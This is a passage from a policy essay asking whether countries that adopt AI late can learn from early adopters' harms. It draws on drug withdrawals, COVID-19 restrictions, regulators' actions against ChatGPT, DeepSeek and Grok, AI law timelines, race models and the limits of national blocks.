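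Onakpoya and colleagues also report that withdrawals were less likely in Africa than elsewhere. They divided the number of different products withdrawn on each continent by its number of countries, which gave 1.2 per country in Africa and 6.2 in Europe. This is an odd measure, since South America withdrew only two more products than Africa (65 against 63) but scores 5.4 because it has just 12 countries. The delays between a first report and a withdrawal are better evidence, and they were mostly longer in African countries than in Europe or North America. According to WHO figures, 39 per cent of African countries lacked adequate capacity to regulate medicines. A regulator with few staff may know about a foreign withdrawal and still be unable to do much about it.

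Deaths should be harder to ignore than other side effects. *Delays in the post-marketing withdrawal of drugs* (Onakpoya, Heneghan and Aronson, 2015) examined 95 drugs that regulators or companies had withdrawn, giving deaths as a reason. At least 16 remained on sale in some countries after two or more other countries had withdrawn them. For 47 per cent of the drugs launched after 1950, more than two years passed between the first reported death and the first withdrawal.

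Doctors recorded the first death linked to the painkiller metamizole in 1952, and Norway and Sweden withdrew the drug in 1974. Sweden brought it back in 1995 and withdrew it again in 1999. Several other countries kept it throughout, some with a new warning on the label.

### When is it reasonable to decide differently?

Different countries can look at the same evidence and rightly reach different decisions. For example, if a medicine prevents 30 deaths in every 100,000 patients and causes 10, a country with no other treatment saves 20 lives by keeping it. A richer country may be able to afford a newer drug that prevents 28 deaths and causes none, so it should withdraw the old one and save 8 more. Onakpoya and colleagues mention cost as one reason why countries differ, and add that the frequency of a side effect may vary between countries, as some researchers have claimed for metamizole.

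Regulators responding to the same evidence may also prefer different remedies. When the diabetes drug troglitazone caused deaths from liver damage, Britain withdrew it, while the United States told doctors to monitor their patients' livers more closely. Monitoring proved insufficient, and the drug left the American market in 2000, more than two years after Britain had withdrawn it.

Some failures to act on other countries' drug withdrawals are hard to defend. Governments use essential medicines lists to decide which drugs to pay for first, so listing a dangerous drug gives it priority for funding. Charles, Onakpoya and colleagues (2019), in *Withdrawn medicines included in the essential medicines lists of 136 countries*, checked the lists of 137 countries and found that all but one included at least one medicine that another country had withdrawn or refused to approve. The typical list had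 five such medicines.

Many of these may have been sound choices. Bangladesh banned the antibiotic neomycin in 1982, but 105 countries still listed it, and Charles and colleagues think that may be reasonable. They are more worried about 11 medicines that had left the market worldwide. One was thioridazine, a schizophrenia drug that can disturb the heart's rhythm. It disappeared from markets in 2005, yet 39 countries still listed it, including Peru on a list from 2012 and Tanzania and Mozambique on lists from 2017.

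Even this figure is imperfect evidence. Venezuela's list dated from 2004, a year before the withdrawal, so it can't show whether Venezuela learned from it. Doctors may also ignore an outdated list. But an official list that still recommends a drug twelve years after everyone stopped selling it suggests that nobody had checked it.

Whether a government has learned therefore depends on whether it has looked at the foreign evidence and has a reason for its decision. A ministry that reviewed the deaths from metamizole and kept the drug because its patients could afford nothing else has learned as much as Norway did, while a ministry that kept it without ever holding a review has learned nothing. The drug is on sale in both countries, so counts of withdrawals do not show how often governments fail to learn. They do show that a warning in one country very often fails to produce the same action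 elsewhere.

The record-writing program raises the same difficulty. If Norway bans it and Peru doesn't, Peru may have ignored the evidence, or its clinics may have kept so few records before the program that records with an occasional invented diagnosis are still an improvement.

### COVID-19: quick to follow

In the first weeks of the COVID-19 pandemic, governments quickly followed one another in imposing restrictions. Sebhatu, Wennberg and colleagues (2020), in *Explaining the homogeneous diffusion of COVID-19 nonpharmaceutical interventions across heterogeneous countries*, studied the members of the OECD, a group of mostly rich democracies. Almost 80 per cent of them adopted the same four restrictions within two weeks in March 2020, despite large differences in their hospitals, populations and how far the virus had spread.

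Sebhatu and colleagues analysed 138 decisions by 36 countries between 15 January and 30 March. Their model estimates the rate at which a country that has not yet adopted a measure, such as closing schools, does so on a given day:

h(t) = h0(t) × exp(β1X1 + β2X2 + …)

Here h0(t) is a baseline rate that depends on how long ago the country recorded its first case. The Xs are features such as the country's wealth, hospital beds and death rate, and the number of countries in its region that have already adopted the measure. Each β measures how strongly a feature speeds up or slows adoption.

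Each earlier adoption in the region multiplied a country's rate of adoption by about 1.32, with a margin of error from 1.13 to 1.54. If three other countries in the region had closed their schools, a country's rate of closing its own was about 2.3 times (1.32³) as high as if none had. The number of deaths in a country was a poor predictor of its decisions.

More democratic countries were slower to act but responded more to their neighbours. Estimates by Sebhatu and colleagues imply that another adoption in the region raised a country's own adoption rate by very roughly 15 per cent if it scored 70 on the 100-point democracy scale they used, and 50 per cent if it scored 90.

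Governments that followed their European neighbours within days could have learned from only one result, China's. China had locked down Wuhan on 23 January and was reporting few new cases by the middle of March. Nobody could yet tell how well the neighbours' measures were working, because a death from COVID-19 usually comes several weeks after the infection.

That doesn't quite prove imitation, however. The main model accounts for deaths at home but not in neighbouring countries. If Austria sees its neighbours close their schools, it may reasonably infer that the virus is near and that its own outbreak is about to grow. Sebhatu and colleagues call their finding apparent mimicry and leave later research to distinguish learning from emulation and coercion.

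Later data make imitation look more likely. In *Decision-Making in the Dark*, Curini, Daniele and Stanig (2025) tracked daily restrictions in OECD countries from January 2020 to March 2022. Countries tended to tighten their rules in the days after their neighbours did, but the researchers detected no effect when neighbours relaxed theirs.

A government that learned from results should have looked at both what other countries did and what happened afterwards. If Denmark reopens its schools and infections stay low, for example, that is useful evidence for Germany. *Policy emulation and government intervention*, a summary by one of the three researchers for the free-market think tank IREF, concludes that governments copied the nearest countries instead of the ones that had contained the virus best. A rise in neighbours' strictness had about twice the effect on a government's own strictness as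 a comparable rise in deaths at home, with each rise measured against its usual variation.

The summary suggests several reasons why restrictions outlasted their usefulness. Politicians who had defended a measure did not want to look inconsistent, and special committees owed their existence to the emergency. People also tended to overestimate the risk of reopening and underestimate the harm of staying closed.

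A more charitable explanation is that a government might sensibly want stronger evidence before relaxing a rule than before tightening it. Reopening too early may fill its hospitals, while reopening too late does large but less visible harm. Countries also differed in how well they could cope with a mistake. In the winter of 2020–21, Switzerland opened its ski resorts because it trusted its hospitals to manage a new wave, while Italy lacked that confidence and kept its resorts closed, and both may have been right. This would explain some of the asymmetry, but it does less to explain why a government that was learning would give more attention to the nearest countries than to the most successful ones.

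Curini and colleagues found that countries with weaker institutions copied their neighbours more. This seems to conflict with Sebhatu and colleagues' result for democracies, but the two studies measured different things over different periods. A country can hold free elections and have a weak civil service, and the first ten weeks of the pandemic may not resemble the following two years.

Imitation also makes the evidence look stronger than it is. Suppose nine governments must decide whether a measure works, and each has a 70 per cent chance of judging correctly. If they judge independently, the majority will be right about 90 per cent of the time. If eight of them copy the first, all nine will agree, but the chance that they are right is still 70 per cent. A tenth government that sees nine others with the same rule may think the question is settled, even though only one of them examined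 it.

### What made learning easier

Leaded petrol is the clearest example of learning in these cases, although the learning came late. The lesson was easier to use partly because lead damages children's brains in the same way everywhere, so countries could learn most of what they needed to know from a study done elsewhere. Unleaded petrol was also a tested replacement that any country could buy, and measurements clearly showed that the lead in children's blood fell soon after the lead in petrol did. The benefits and risks of medicines depend much more on local circumstances, and governments responded to COVID-19 before most of the results were in.

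Governments also needed someone to bring them the lesson directly. The WHO has long published a list of medicines that countries have banned or withdrawn, yet Charles and colleagues still found such medicines on nearly every national list. UNEP's partnership went further by sending experts to ministries and helping them write a timetable. This suggests that publishing the evidence is often not enough, particularly for governments with few specialists of their own. Having specialists is not enough either if the officials in charge have other priorities, as happened in New Zealand.

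With only one fairly clear success, nobody can say which of these conditions is essential. AI seems likely to meet some of them for some harms. For example, if a program invents diagnoses, a government can probably compare it with a rival program or handwritten records, and switch to one of those. But the program's error rate may vary with local language and habits, so Norwegian results would be less reliable for Peru than American results on lead were for Benin.

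Time is a more serious obstacle. For medicines launched after 1960, the median delay between the first report and the first withdrawal was three years. If AI regulators were as slow as drug regulators, Vietnam, which lags the United States by eight or nine months, would have more than two years of comparable exposure before the United States acted. Vietnam could act on the first reports itself, but it would have to judge weak evidence without knowing how anyone else's remedy had worked.

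### Australia's minimum age for social media

Other governments are now watching Australia, a first mover in a closely related field. Since 10 December 2025, it has required large social media platforms, including TikTok, Instagram and YouTube, to take reasonable steps to stop children under 16 from having accounts. A platform that fails to do so risks a fine of up to A$49.5 million.

Other governments moved quickly:

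| Country | Step | When | Relative to the start of Australia's law |
|---|---|---|---|
| Denmark | The government and other parties agreed on a minimum age of 15 | early November 2025 | about five weeks before |
| Malaysia | The government announced a minimum age of 16 for 2026 | late November 2025 | two to three weeks before |
| France | The National Assembly voted for a minimum age of 15 | late January 2026 | about seven weeks after |
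| Spain | The prime minister announced a minimum age of 16 | early February 2026 | about eight weeks after |

None of the four waited to find out whether the law made children better off. Denmark and Malaysia committed themselves before it came into force. By the time the French and Spanish politicians acted, the main result available was a count from mid-January, when Australia's online safety regulator said that platforms had removed or restricted about 4.7 million accounts. That count does not indicate whether children slept better, felt less anxious or opened new accounts with a false date of birth. Australia's law calls for an independent review within two years, so a full assessment may not appear until late 2027.

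Australia's example does not fully explain these countries' policies. Norway's government proposed a minimum age of 15 in October 2024, a month before Australia's parliament passed its law. France passed a law in 2023 requiring parental consent for users under 15, though it never took effect. Parents in many countries were worried about the same apps at the same time, so their governments might have reached similar conclusions independently, as in one of the models that Volden, Ting and Carpenter compared.

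Some governments set out to learn from Australia. In September 2025 Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission, said she was watching Australia closely and would ask a panel of experts for advice. Britain announced a consultation in January 2026 and planned to send ministers to Australia.

Later adopters of a law requiring platforms to check ages could learn some things within weeks, such as whether platforms obey it and whether the checks lock out adults by mistake. Late starters learned similar things about removing lead, and these lessons could make a later law cheaper and easier to enforce. The effects on children's health, which are the reason for the law, will take years to measure.

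A country that has already legislated can still use Australia's results to amend or repeal its own law. Researchers may even find it easier to compare age limits if several countries set different ones. But if the pandemic is any guide, governments will find it easier to copy a new restriction than to follow a neighbour that drops one.

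## How fast governments have acted on AI

The argument's fourth premise is that governments can and do act on what they have learned. But a government can understand what went wrong in another country and still do nothing. Its laws may not cover the problem, its staff may be unable to examine the system, or its ministers may want the benefits too much.

So far, government agencies with emergency powers have restricted particular AI products within days or weeks, while new AI laws have mostly taken years.

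### Italy suspends ChatGPT

On 20 March 2023 a fault in ChatGPT let some users see the titles of other people's conversations, according to PPC Land, a marketing news site. Ten days later Italy's data protection authority, the Garante, ordered OpenAI to stop processing Italian users' data, and OpenAI blocked ChatGPT in Italy. The Garante moved quickly partly because its president could issue an urgent order alone. The Garante's *Provvedimento dell'11 aprile 2023* (2023) records that his colleagues ratified the order on 8 April.

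The Garante's order took ten days by the most generous count. But the Garante also objected to how OpenAI used personal data for training and to the lack of age checks, and both problems dated from ChatGPT's release on 30 November 2022. Counted from the release, the order took 120 days.

No other EU country suspended ChatGPT, although Germany's data protection commissioner said that Germany could follow Italy (Inquirer Business, *European privacy watchdog creates ChatGPT task force*, 2023). France and Spain opened inquiries two weeks after the Italian order, and France's digital minister said that blocking ChatGPT was not the answer (Blocman, *ChatGPT scrutinised by data protection agencies*, 2023). On the day the inquiries opened, European regulators set up a joint task force to share information about possible enforcement, according to a report by their common board (EDPB, 2024).

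Italy's order changed ChatGPT. The Garante listed its conditions in a press release of 12 April, *ChatGPT* (2023), including a clear notice about data use, a declaration of age and a way for people to object to training on their data. ChatGPT returned on 28 April, 29 days after the order, as Chan (2023) reported in *ChatGPT is back in Italy after OpenAI met regulators’ privacy demands*. OpenAI offered its new opt-out form to all European users, according to Privacy Laws & Business' *Italy’s Garante imposes and then withdraws a ban on ChatGPT*. French and Spanish users therefore got part of the remedy without an order from their own regulators.

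Italy's data protection authority, the Garante, fined OpenAI €15 million in November 2024, partly for lacking age verification and failing to run an information campaign that the authority had demanded. According to Cross-Border Data Forum's *Generative AI and GDPR Enforcement in Europe* (2026), a Rome court suspended the decision in March 2025 and annulled it a year later. The court held that the Garante had lost authority over the case in February 2024, when Ireland's regulator recognized OpenAI's Dublin subsidiary as the company's European base, and did not consider whether OpenAI had broken the law. European law still lets other national regulators issue urgent orders, but normally for no more than three months.

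### DeepSeek's first weeks

The Chinese company DeepSeek released its R1 model on 20 January 2025, and millions of people downloaded its chatbot within days. Governments reacted much faster than they had to ChatGPT. The dates come from the law firm Lewis Silkin (2025), Lim's *South Korea’s government is the latest to block China’s DeepSeek* (2025), Euronews (2025) and a list in Insurance Journal (2026).

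| Government | Measure | Date in 2025 | Time after release |
|---|---|---|---|
| Italy | Ordered DeepSeek to stop processing Italians' data | 30 January | 10 days |
| Taiwan | Banned it in government departments | 3 February | 14 days |
| Australia | Banned it on government devices | 4 February | 15 days |
| South Korea | Blocked it on official devices | 6 February | 17 days |
| South Korea | Suspended new downloads of the app | 15 February | 26 days |
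| Germany | Asked Apple and Google to remove the app | June | about 5 months |
| Czech Republic | Banned it in public administration | July | 5 to 6 months |
| Netherlands | Announced a ban for civil servants | late July | about 6 months |

These governments noticed the problem almost immediately because DeepSeek's own privacy policy stated that it kept users' requests and files on computers in China. Most of them were also restricting only their own staff, which required no new law and few inspectors. Taiwan and Australia acted within five days of Italy, too soon to have learned anything from the Italian order, and were probably reacting to the same privacy policy.

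It is hard to say what Italy's order on DeepSeek achieved. DeepSeek told the Garante that it did not operate in Italy and that European law did not apply to it, according to the Garante's *Intelligenza artificiale* (2025). The order, *Provvedimento del 30 gennaio 2025* (2025), shows that DeepSeek had already removed its app from the Italian app stores and that its website still worked on the day of the order.

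South Korea won more concessions from DeepSeek. The company had over a million weekly users there when it launched, and the suspension did not apply to its website, according to ThaiCERT's *South Korea Temporarily Suspends DeepSeek App Downloads Over Data Protection Concerns* (2025). But the regulator later inspected the service and found that DeepSeek had transferred user data and prompts without permission, The Sun Malaysia reports. DeepSeek revised its privacy policy, published a Korean version and resumed downloads on 28 April, 72 days after the suspension. It accepted only some of the regulator's recommendations, according to Asia Business Daily's *DeepSeek Resumes App Downloads in Korea After Two Months*.

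### Grok, everywhere at once

Around 24 December 2025, the social network X began letting users alter other people's photographs with Grok, the chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI. Many used it to digitally undress women, and sometimes children. People in many countries received the feature at about the same time, so the lead time, L, was close to zero.

India's government was among the first to act. On 2 January it gave X 72 hours to remove unlawful images and report back. Indonesia blocked Grok on 10 January, Malaysia did so the next day and the Philippines followed within a week. Britain's online safety regulator opened a formal investigation on 12 January, California's attorney general on 14 January and the European Commission on 26 January.

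X had restricted the feature to paying subscribers on 9 January. On 14 January it announced that Grok would no longer edit pictures of real people to put them in revealing clothing. Malaysia lifted its block after 12 days and Indonesia after 22.

| | ChatGPT | DeepSeek | Grok's image editing |
|---|---|---|---|
| First country to restrict it | Italy, 120 days after release | Italy, 10 days after release | Indonesia, about 17 days after release |
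| Next country | none in the EU | Taiwan, 4 days after Italy | Malaysia, 1 day after Indonesia |
| Developer's main concession | 29 days after the first restriction | 88 days after the first restriction, in South Korea | 4 days after the first restriction |

Governments took about a week longer to block Grok than to restrict DeepSeek, but X gave in much sooner than either of the other developers, perhaps partly because so many governments complained in the same fortnight. The timing of those complaints supports the idea that a simultaneous rollout gives governments a shared motive to act. It also helped that the most serious of these images were already illegal in many countries, so regulators did not have to argue about whether they were harmful.

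The concession only partly worked. When Reuters reporters tested Grok in mid and late January, it still often produced sexualized images of people who had not consented to them.

Even a fast response came late for the victims. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, estimated that Grok produced about 3 million sexualized images in the 11 days from 29 December, about 23,000 of which appeared to show children. Every national block came after those 11 days. If X had released the feature in Indonesia a month after the United States, its 14 January announcement would have come before Indonesia got the feature. A short delay between countries can therefore help a lot when a developer changes a product quickly. But the developer decides when each country gets a feature, and X had no obvious reason to wait.

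### New laws take longer

The European Commission proposed the AI Act on 21 April 2021. ChatGPT appeared 19 months later, and lawmakers then added rules for general-purpose models to the proposal. The Act came into force on 1 August 2024, but its duties begin in stages. The most detailed duties apply to "high-risk" systems, such as those that help decide who gets a job or a loan.

Most of those duties were due to begin on 2 August 2026. In November 2025 the Commission proposed postponing them, partly because the technical standards companies needed were not ready and partly to reduce the burden on European firms. The amending law came into force on 27 July 2026, six days before the old deadline. It delayed the duties by 16 months for stand-alone systems and 12 months for AI built into products such as medical devices.

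| Measure | Formal start | Begins to apply | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act: banned practices | 21 April 2021 | 2 February 2025 | 3 years 9 months |
| EU AI Act: general-purpose models | 21 April 2021 | 2 August 2025 | 4 years 3 months |
| EU AI Act: stand-alone high-risk systems | 21 April 2021 | 2 December 2027 | 6 years 7 months |
| EU AI Act: high-risk systems in products | 21 April 2021 | 2 August 2028 | 7 years 3 months |
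| EU law postponing the high-risk duties | 19 November 2025 | 27 July 2026 | 8 months |
| New York's RAISE Act | March 2025 | 1 January 2027 | 1 year 10 months |
| China's rules on human-like AI services | 27 December 2025 | 15 July 2026 | 6½ months |

The EU took more than three years to pass the AI Act and eight months to pass an amending law that postponed its central duties. Legislators also used the amending law to respond to the scandal over the wave of Grok images. From 2 December 2026, a little over eleven months after that wave, it bans AI systems for making intimate images of people without their consent.

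New York's legislature passed the RAISE Act, which covers developers of the most advanced models, about three months after its sponsors introduced it. The governor signed it six months later, after negotiating changes that brought it closer to California's law, and companies then had a year to prepare. New York could borrow much of the text from another state, but that saved little time at the later stages.

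China's rules cover chatbots that imitate a human personality, including AI companions. A regulator published the draft and then issued the final version with other agencies. The process was fast partly because the legislature didn't vote on the rules. Fast rule-making doesn't guarantee enforcement. Sarosh Nagar and David Eaves of University College London note in *Will AI Produce the Next Great Divergence?* (2026) that China's 2022 deepfake rules were often poorly applied.

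All these durations leave out the time before anyone made a formal proposal. A Belgian newspaper reported in March 2023 that a man had killed himself after weeks of conversation with a chatbot. China took more than three years to respond, counting from that report.

Vietnam trails the United States by eight or nine months, and of the laws in the table that restrict AI, only China's went from draft to application in that time. Peru may be up to about three years behind Norway, which is long enough to draft and apply a law like New York's but not rules like the AI Act's high-risk duties. A late adopter can save time by copying another country's law, but the rules it copies may not have been tried yet. South Korea's AI law took effect in January 2026 with duties for "high-impact" AI that are somewhat like the EU's high-risk duties, which the EU will not start applying until almost two years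 later.

### Copying the adoption and not the caution

Besides being slow to act, a government might not want to restrain AI at all. If Peru sees Norway's clinics treating more patients since they bought the record-writing program, Peru's ministers may decide to buy it sooner. Military or economic rivals have an even stronger reason to hurry. On this view, late adopters learn from early ones that AI is worth adopting.

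Stafford, Trager and Dafoe (2022) modelled the military version of this problem in *Safety Not Guaranteed*, published by the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI). In their model, two states race for a technology that gives the winner a decisive strategic advantage. Each has a level of knowledge from 1 to 3, which rises by chance over time. In every period a state can wait, deploy the most powerful version it knows how to build or, if it knows enough, deploy a weaker version that it understands better. The powerful version gives it a better chance of winning but a higher risk of a disaster that would hurt both sides. At level 3 a state has mastered the technology and runs no risk of causing a disaster.

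The winner's payoff is 0 and the loser's is −e, while a disaster gives both states −1. The number e, between 0 and 1, represents *enmity*, which is how bad it is to lose to this particular rival compared with a disaster.

A simplified version shows why a state that is behind might gamble. Assume that it has one chance to deploy before its rival wins. Its attempt wins with probability w, causes a disaster with probability δ and otherwise fails. Waiting is worth −e. Deploying is worth −δ − (1 − w − δ) × e, which is better if

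e × (w + δ) > δ

Stafford and colleagues set δ at 11 per cent in one of their examples. If the state also has an 11 per cent chance of winning, it should gamble whenever losing is more than half as bad as a disaster. If it has only a 1 per cent chance, it should gamble only when losing is more than about 92 per cent as bad. A state that is far behind will therefore usually give up, while one that is fairly close may take the risk.

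The full model has a similar result. When enmity is high and the laggard is fairly capable, the shared risk falls if the laggard catches up, because it can then compete with a version it understands better. When enmity is moderate or the laggard is weak, the laggard waits, and catching up makes the race more dangerous. A gap of a year or two may therefore be the most dangerous arrangement between serious rivals, even though the argument from uneven adoption treats such a gap as time to learn.

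This applies to only a few countries. Stafford and colleagues think Britain would be unlikely to sacrifice safety to catch up with an American weapon, and Peru has even less reason to fear Norway's use of AI in medical records. The model also leaves out learning from others. Each state's knowledge grows independently, and a disaster ends the game for both. The model therefore cannot show what a lagging state would do after its rival had a smaller accident, which is the case that matters here.

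In *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025), Gilad Abiri, a law professor at Peking University, uses the term "Regulation Sacrifice" for the belief that a country must give up safety rules to win the AI race. His evidence that governments hold this belief includes American pressure on allies to deregulate and Vice President Vance's warning at the Paris AI summit that excessive regulation could "kill a transformative industry". Vance spoke 22 days after DeepSeek released R1. In May 2025, the U.S. House of Representatives voted to bar states from regulating AI for ten years, and supporters warned that the country would otherwise lose to China.

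Abiri thinks it is a mistake to sacrifice regulation for a lead in AI. He argues that such a lead does not last, since the performance gap between American and Chinese systems shrank from 9 to 2 per cent in thirteen months. He adds that good regulation often helps innovation, and that a race without rules gives every country's enemies better tools for propaganda, cyberattacks and biological weapons.

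The first point is the strongest, but it also suggests that late adopters may have little time to respond. If capabilities spread between rivals within months, dangerous ones may reach other countries just as fast. The second point is weaker because, as Abiri acknowledges, much of the research on regulation and innovation concerns environmental rules. Even if he is right on all three points, he has shown only that governments would be unwise to race, and they may do so anyway.

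### Can an accident change a government's mind?

The reply to the race argument is that a visible accident can make restraint more attractive. Stafford and colleagues' model gives this some support. In their example with low enmity (e = 0.3), if the most powerful version a state can deploy carries less than about a 17 per cent risk of disaster, both states always deploy the most powerful version they can. If the risk is above about 20 per cent, neither deploys anything while one is ahead, and they use only the weaker version if the laggard draws level. An accident that convinced both governments that the risk was 25 per cent rather than 15 could therefore stop them from deploying the most powerful version.

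If engineers learned from the accident and brought the risk back below the threshold, to 15 per cent, both states would deploy again. In the model, the total risk of disaster can rise after such a safety improvement, because the states switch to more powerful versions. Higher enmity raises the threshold, so it would take a worse accident to stop them.

Governments have reacted quickly to a nuclear accident abroad. Four days after the Fukushima disaster began in Japan in March 2011, Germany's government announced the temporary closure of the country's oldest reactors, and in June its parliament voted to close all German reactors by 2022. China stopped approving new plants within a week, reviewed plant safety and resumed approvals about 19 months later. The two governments reached different conclusions from the same accident; Germany already had a strong anti-nuclear movement, while China wanted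 much more electricity.

Rival governments have acted more slowly. In 1954, fallout from an American hydrogen bomb test sickened the crew of a Japanese fishing boat, and one man died. The United States and the Soviet Union signed a treaty against testing in the atmosphere in August 1963, more than nine years later and ten months after the Cuban missile crisis. Both continued to test underground and build more weapons afterward.

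Governments' record on AI is also mixed. Italy and South Korea restricted DeepSeek after its release, but in early February Russia's president told Sberbank, the country's largest bank, to work with Chinese researchers on AI, according to Insurance Journal. The US Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year ban on state AI laws, even though the ban had looked like a clear victory for the race argument. Governments did act against Grok's images, but Indonesia and Malaysia, which blocked Grok, had no AI companies competing with xAI and so gave up little.

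The race argument seems right about the few governments that see AI as a contest for power, at least until an accident frightens them badly. It applies much less to the rest, which mostly buy AI from abroad and can restrict one product and switch to another. Their larger problem is whether they are able to act.

### Few experts and foreign suppliers

Many governments do not follow the AI frontier closely, and Nagar and Eaves warn that the technical information they receive may be "months or even years" out of date. That delay counts towards R, and a nine-month delay would use up all of Vietnam's lead time.

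Nagar and Eaves suggest several remedies: a presence in Silicon Valley, like that of Britain's AI Security Institute; a public laboratory that experiments with the technology, like France's; and joining information-sharing agreements like the one between the British and American institutes. A poor country might be able to afford the last of these, but it would have to persuade the other countries to let it in.

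They also say that if AI improves slowly and spreads quickly around the world, governments have time to adapt and can copy what works elsewhere. In their account, if it improves quickly and stays concentrated in a few countries, only those countries build agencies to deal with it. This weakens the argument that uneven adoption would give other countries time to respond. A country with little AI has more time to prepare but less reason to hire inspectors, so it may reach heavy use without anyone who knows how to examine a system.

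Rich governments can struggle too. PPC Land reports that only 1.3 per cent of cases under the EU's data protection law ended in a fine between 2018 and 2023. In January 2025 an EU court ruled that Ireland's regulator had acted unlawfully by refusing to investigate a complaint that campaigners had filed about Meta in May 2018. Ireland's regulator oversees most of the big American technology companies because their European headquarters are in Dublin. After OpenAI's Irish subsidiary gained recognition, other European regulators that had opened investigations sent their files to Ireland too.

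A government also has less power over a supplier that would lose little by leaving. In May 2023 OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said the company might leave the EU if it could not comply with the AI Act, though he withdrew the threat within days. A developer willing to say that about a market of some 450 million people may not change much for Peru's 34 million. South Korea won concessions from DeepSeek, but it is a large and wealthy market. X gave Indonesia and Malaysia what they wanted while Britain, the EU and California were all investigating the same feature, and either country might have failed on its own.

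A small country may do better as a customer than as a regulator. Taiwan and Australia banned DeepSeek from government offices, and four American states banned it from state-owned devices, according to GZERO Media. None of them needed the company's cooperation. Peru's health ministry could refuse to buy the record-writing program unless the developer let the ministry's auditors search the records for invented diagnoses. It would have to insist on this before the clinics came to depend on the program, while it could still threaten to cancel the contract.

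## Which harms a country can keep out

The argument's fifth premise is that a national government's actions protect its own country. Peru can refuse to buy the record-writing program, but it has no such choice about spillover, such as criminals abroad using AI to attack its clinics' computers.

The premise therefore depends on how much of a harm is spillover. Call this share k.

| Class of harm | Examples | k |
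|---|---|---|
| Harm from domestic use | wrong welfare decisions, pupils who learn less, dependence on companion chatbots | near 0 |
| Harm that leaks in through banks, websites and networks | fraud, fabricated images, blocked services that people reach anyway | in between |
| Harm that needs no local adoption | cyberattacks, engineered pathogens, loss of control of an AI system, a shift in power between states | near 1 |

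A high k makes waiting less attractive. In the earlier example, where the program had a 20 per cent chance of a flaw costing 40 per period and Peru could not switch back, adopting at once was worth 4 and waiting was worth 8. Now suppose that Norway goes on using the flawed program and that Peru suffers 40k per period even while it stays out. Waiting is then worth

8 − 2 × 0.2 × 40 × k = 8 − 16k

which is less than 4 once k is above a quarter. If k is 1, Peru gives up the first period's benefit of 10 and gets no protection in return.

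### Harm from domestic use

A government has most control over the systems it buys itself. From 2016 to 2019, Australia used an automated calculation, far simpler than AI, to look for people who had been overpaid welfare. The calculation spread each person's yearly income evenly over 26 fortnights. Someone who earned A$26,000 in six months and then lost their job appeared to have earned A$1,000 every fortnight, even when they were rightly claiming benefits. Under the scheme, known as Robodebt, the government unlawfully demanded money from hundreds of thousands of people. The scheme posed no risk to claimants in New Zealand, and any government that considered something similar after 2019 could study what had gone wrong.

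Education ministries have less control, because pupils can open a chatbot at home, but they can still learn a good deal from schools elsewhere. *Generative AI Can Harm Learning* (2024), by Hamsa Bastani and colleagues, describes an experiment at a Turkish high school. Pupils who practised mathematics with an ordinary chatbot did 17 per cent worse in a later exam without AI than pupils who had practised without a chatbot. Most of the harm disappeared with another version, which gave hints prepared with teachers instead of answers. A country whose schools adopt AI late could start with that version.

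Staggered adoption protects countries best against harms like these, provided that someone notices the harm and others learn from it. Companion chatbots are harder to keep out. The harm comes from use inside the country, but each person decides alone whether to use one, and the company may have no office there. A government that doesn't want such a service has to block it.

### Does a national block work?

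Italy's suspension of ChatGPT in April 2023 is the best-studied test. OpenAI blocked visitors from Italy, but they could appear to be in another country by using a virtual private network (VPN). *The Unintended Consequences of Censoring Digital Technology* (Kreitmeir and Raschky, 2023) uses data from other EU countries to estimate what would have happened in Italy without the block. On Google's 100-point scale of relative searches, Italians' interest in VPNs was 52 points higher than expected on the first working day and averaged 21 points higher for the week. Use of Tor, a network that hides where a user is, hardly changed overall, but about 10% more people than expected connected through its "bridges", which are harder for websites and networks to detect.

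Kreitmeir and Raschky also followed more than 8,000 programmers in Italy, Austria and France on GitHub. In the first two working days of the block, the chance that an Italian programmer with a listed employer or institution released new software fell by about half, from a daily average of 2.4 per cent. It then recovered. They concluded that programmers lost time looking for a way round the block and soon found one.

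This is plausible, but none of these figures measures how many Italians used ChatGPT that month. Releases are rare, and Kreitmeir and Raschky found no clear change in broader measures of output or among programmers without a listed employer. The recovery could also mean that people had turned to other tools.

*Beyond Code* (2025) also reports a rise in VPN searches and gives an 8.7 per cent fall in programmers' productivity in the first week. Evasion makes such estimates too low. If a share e of users gets round the block,

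measured fall = (1 − e) × fall among those whom the block really stopped

If half of them evaded it, the rest lost about 17 per cent. A high evasion rate is easy to believe, since *The Heterogeneous Productivity Effects of Generative AI* (2024) reports that people were sharing instructions online almost at once.

A block that stops most users may still prevent little harm, because the heaviest users have the strongest reason to evade it. Suppose 10 per cent of a companion chatbot's users suffer 80 per cent of the harm, and all of them install a VPN. Even if the block stopped the other 90 per cent of users, it would prevent at most 20 per cent of the harm.

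Institutions are easier to stop because they need formal arrangements to use AI. A Peruvian hospital, for example, needs a contract, an invoice and a connection to its patient database, and it is unlikely to defy the health ministry by running its records through a VPN. National blocks therefore work best against institutional dependence, which is also the harm that countries are likely to have the most time to respond to.

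### Fraud and fabricated images

In early 2024 fraudsters tricked an employee of the engineering firm Arup in Hong Kong into paying them about US$25 million, using a video call with fabricated versions of his colleagues. It made no difference whether Arup used AI itself. Similarly, Indonesia's block on Grok could stop people in Indonesia from using the chatbot to undress women in photographs, but it could not stop users in other countries from doing this to pictures of Indonesian women.

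Some countries may still get a warning, because criminals probably start where people have money and AI works well in the local language. A bank in Lima can then learn from attacks in Hong Kong to call a customer back on a known number before releasing a large payment. Peru would have this lead time whatever its own rate of adoption, because it comes from the order in which criminals choose their targets. The lead time will shrink as models improve in other languages.

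### Models that nobody can recall

Blocking a service does nothing about an open-weight model that people have already downloaded. Its developer cannot monitor or ban its users either, and others can strip out its safeguards, as Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) points out in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*

The best models are still closed, so the gap between closed and open models gives the world time to prepare. The research group Epoch AI measures this gap with an index that combines many tests. Since January 2026 the gap has averaged four months, or 8 points on the index, which is about the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. AISI looked only at the skills needed for cyberattacks, and Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* has since added its own cyber estimate.

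| Estimate | Skills tested | How far open models trail |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, May 2026 | general | 4 months on average |
| AISI, open models from January to September 2025 | cyber | 6 to 10 months |
| AISI, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro (2026) | cyber | 4 to 7 months |
| Epoch AI, October 2026 | cyber | 6 to 7 months |

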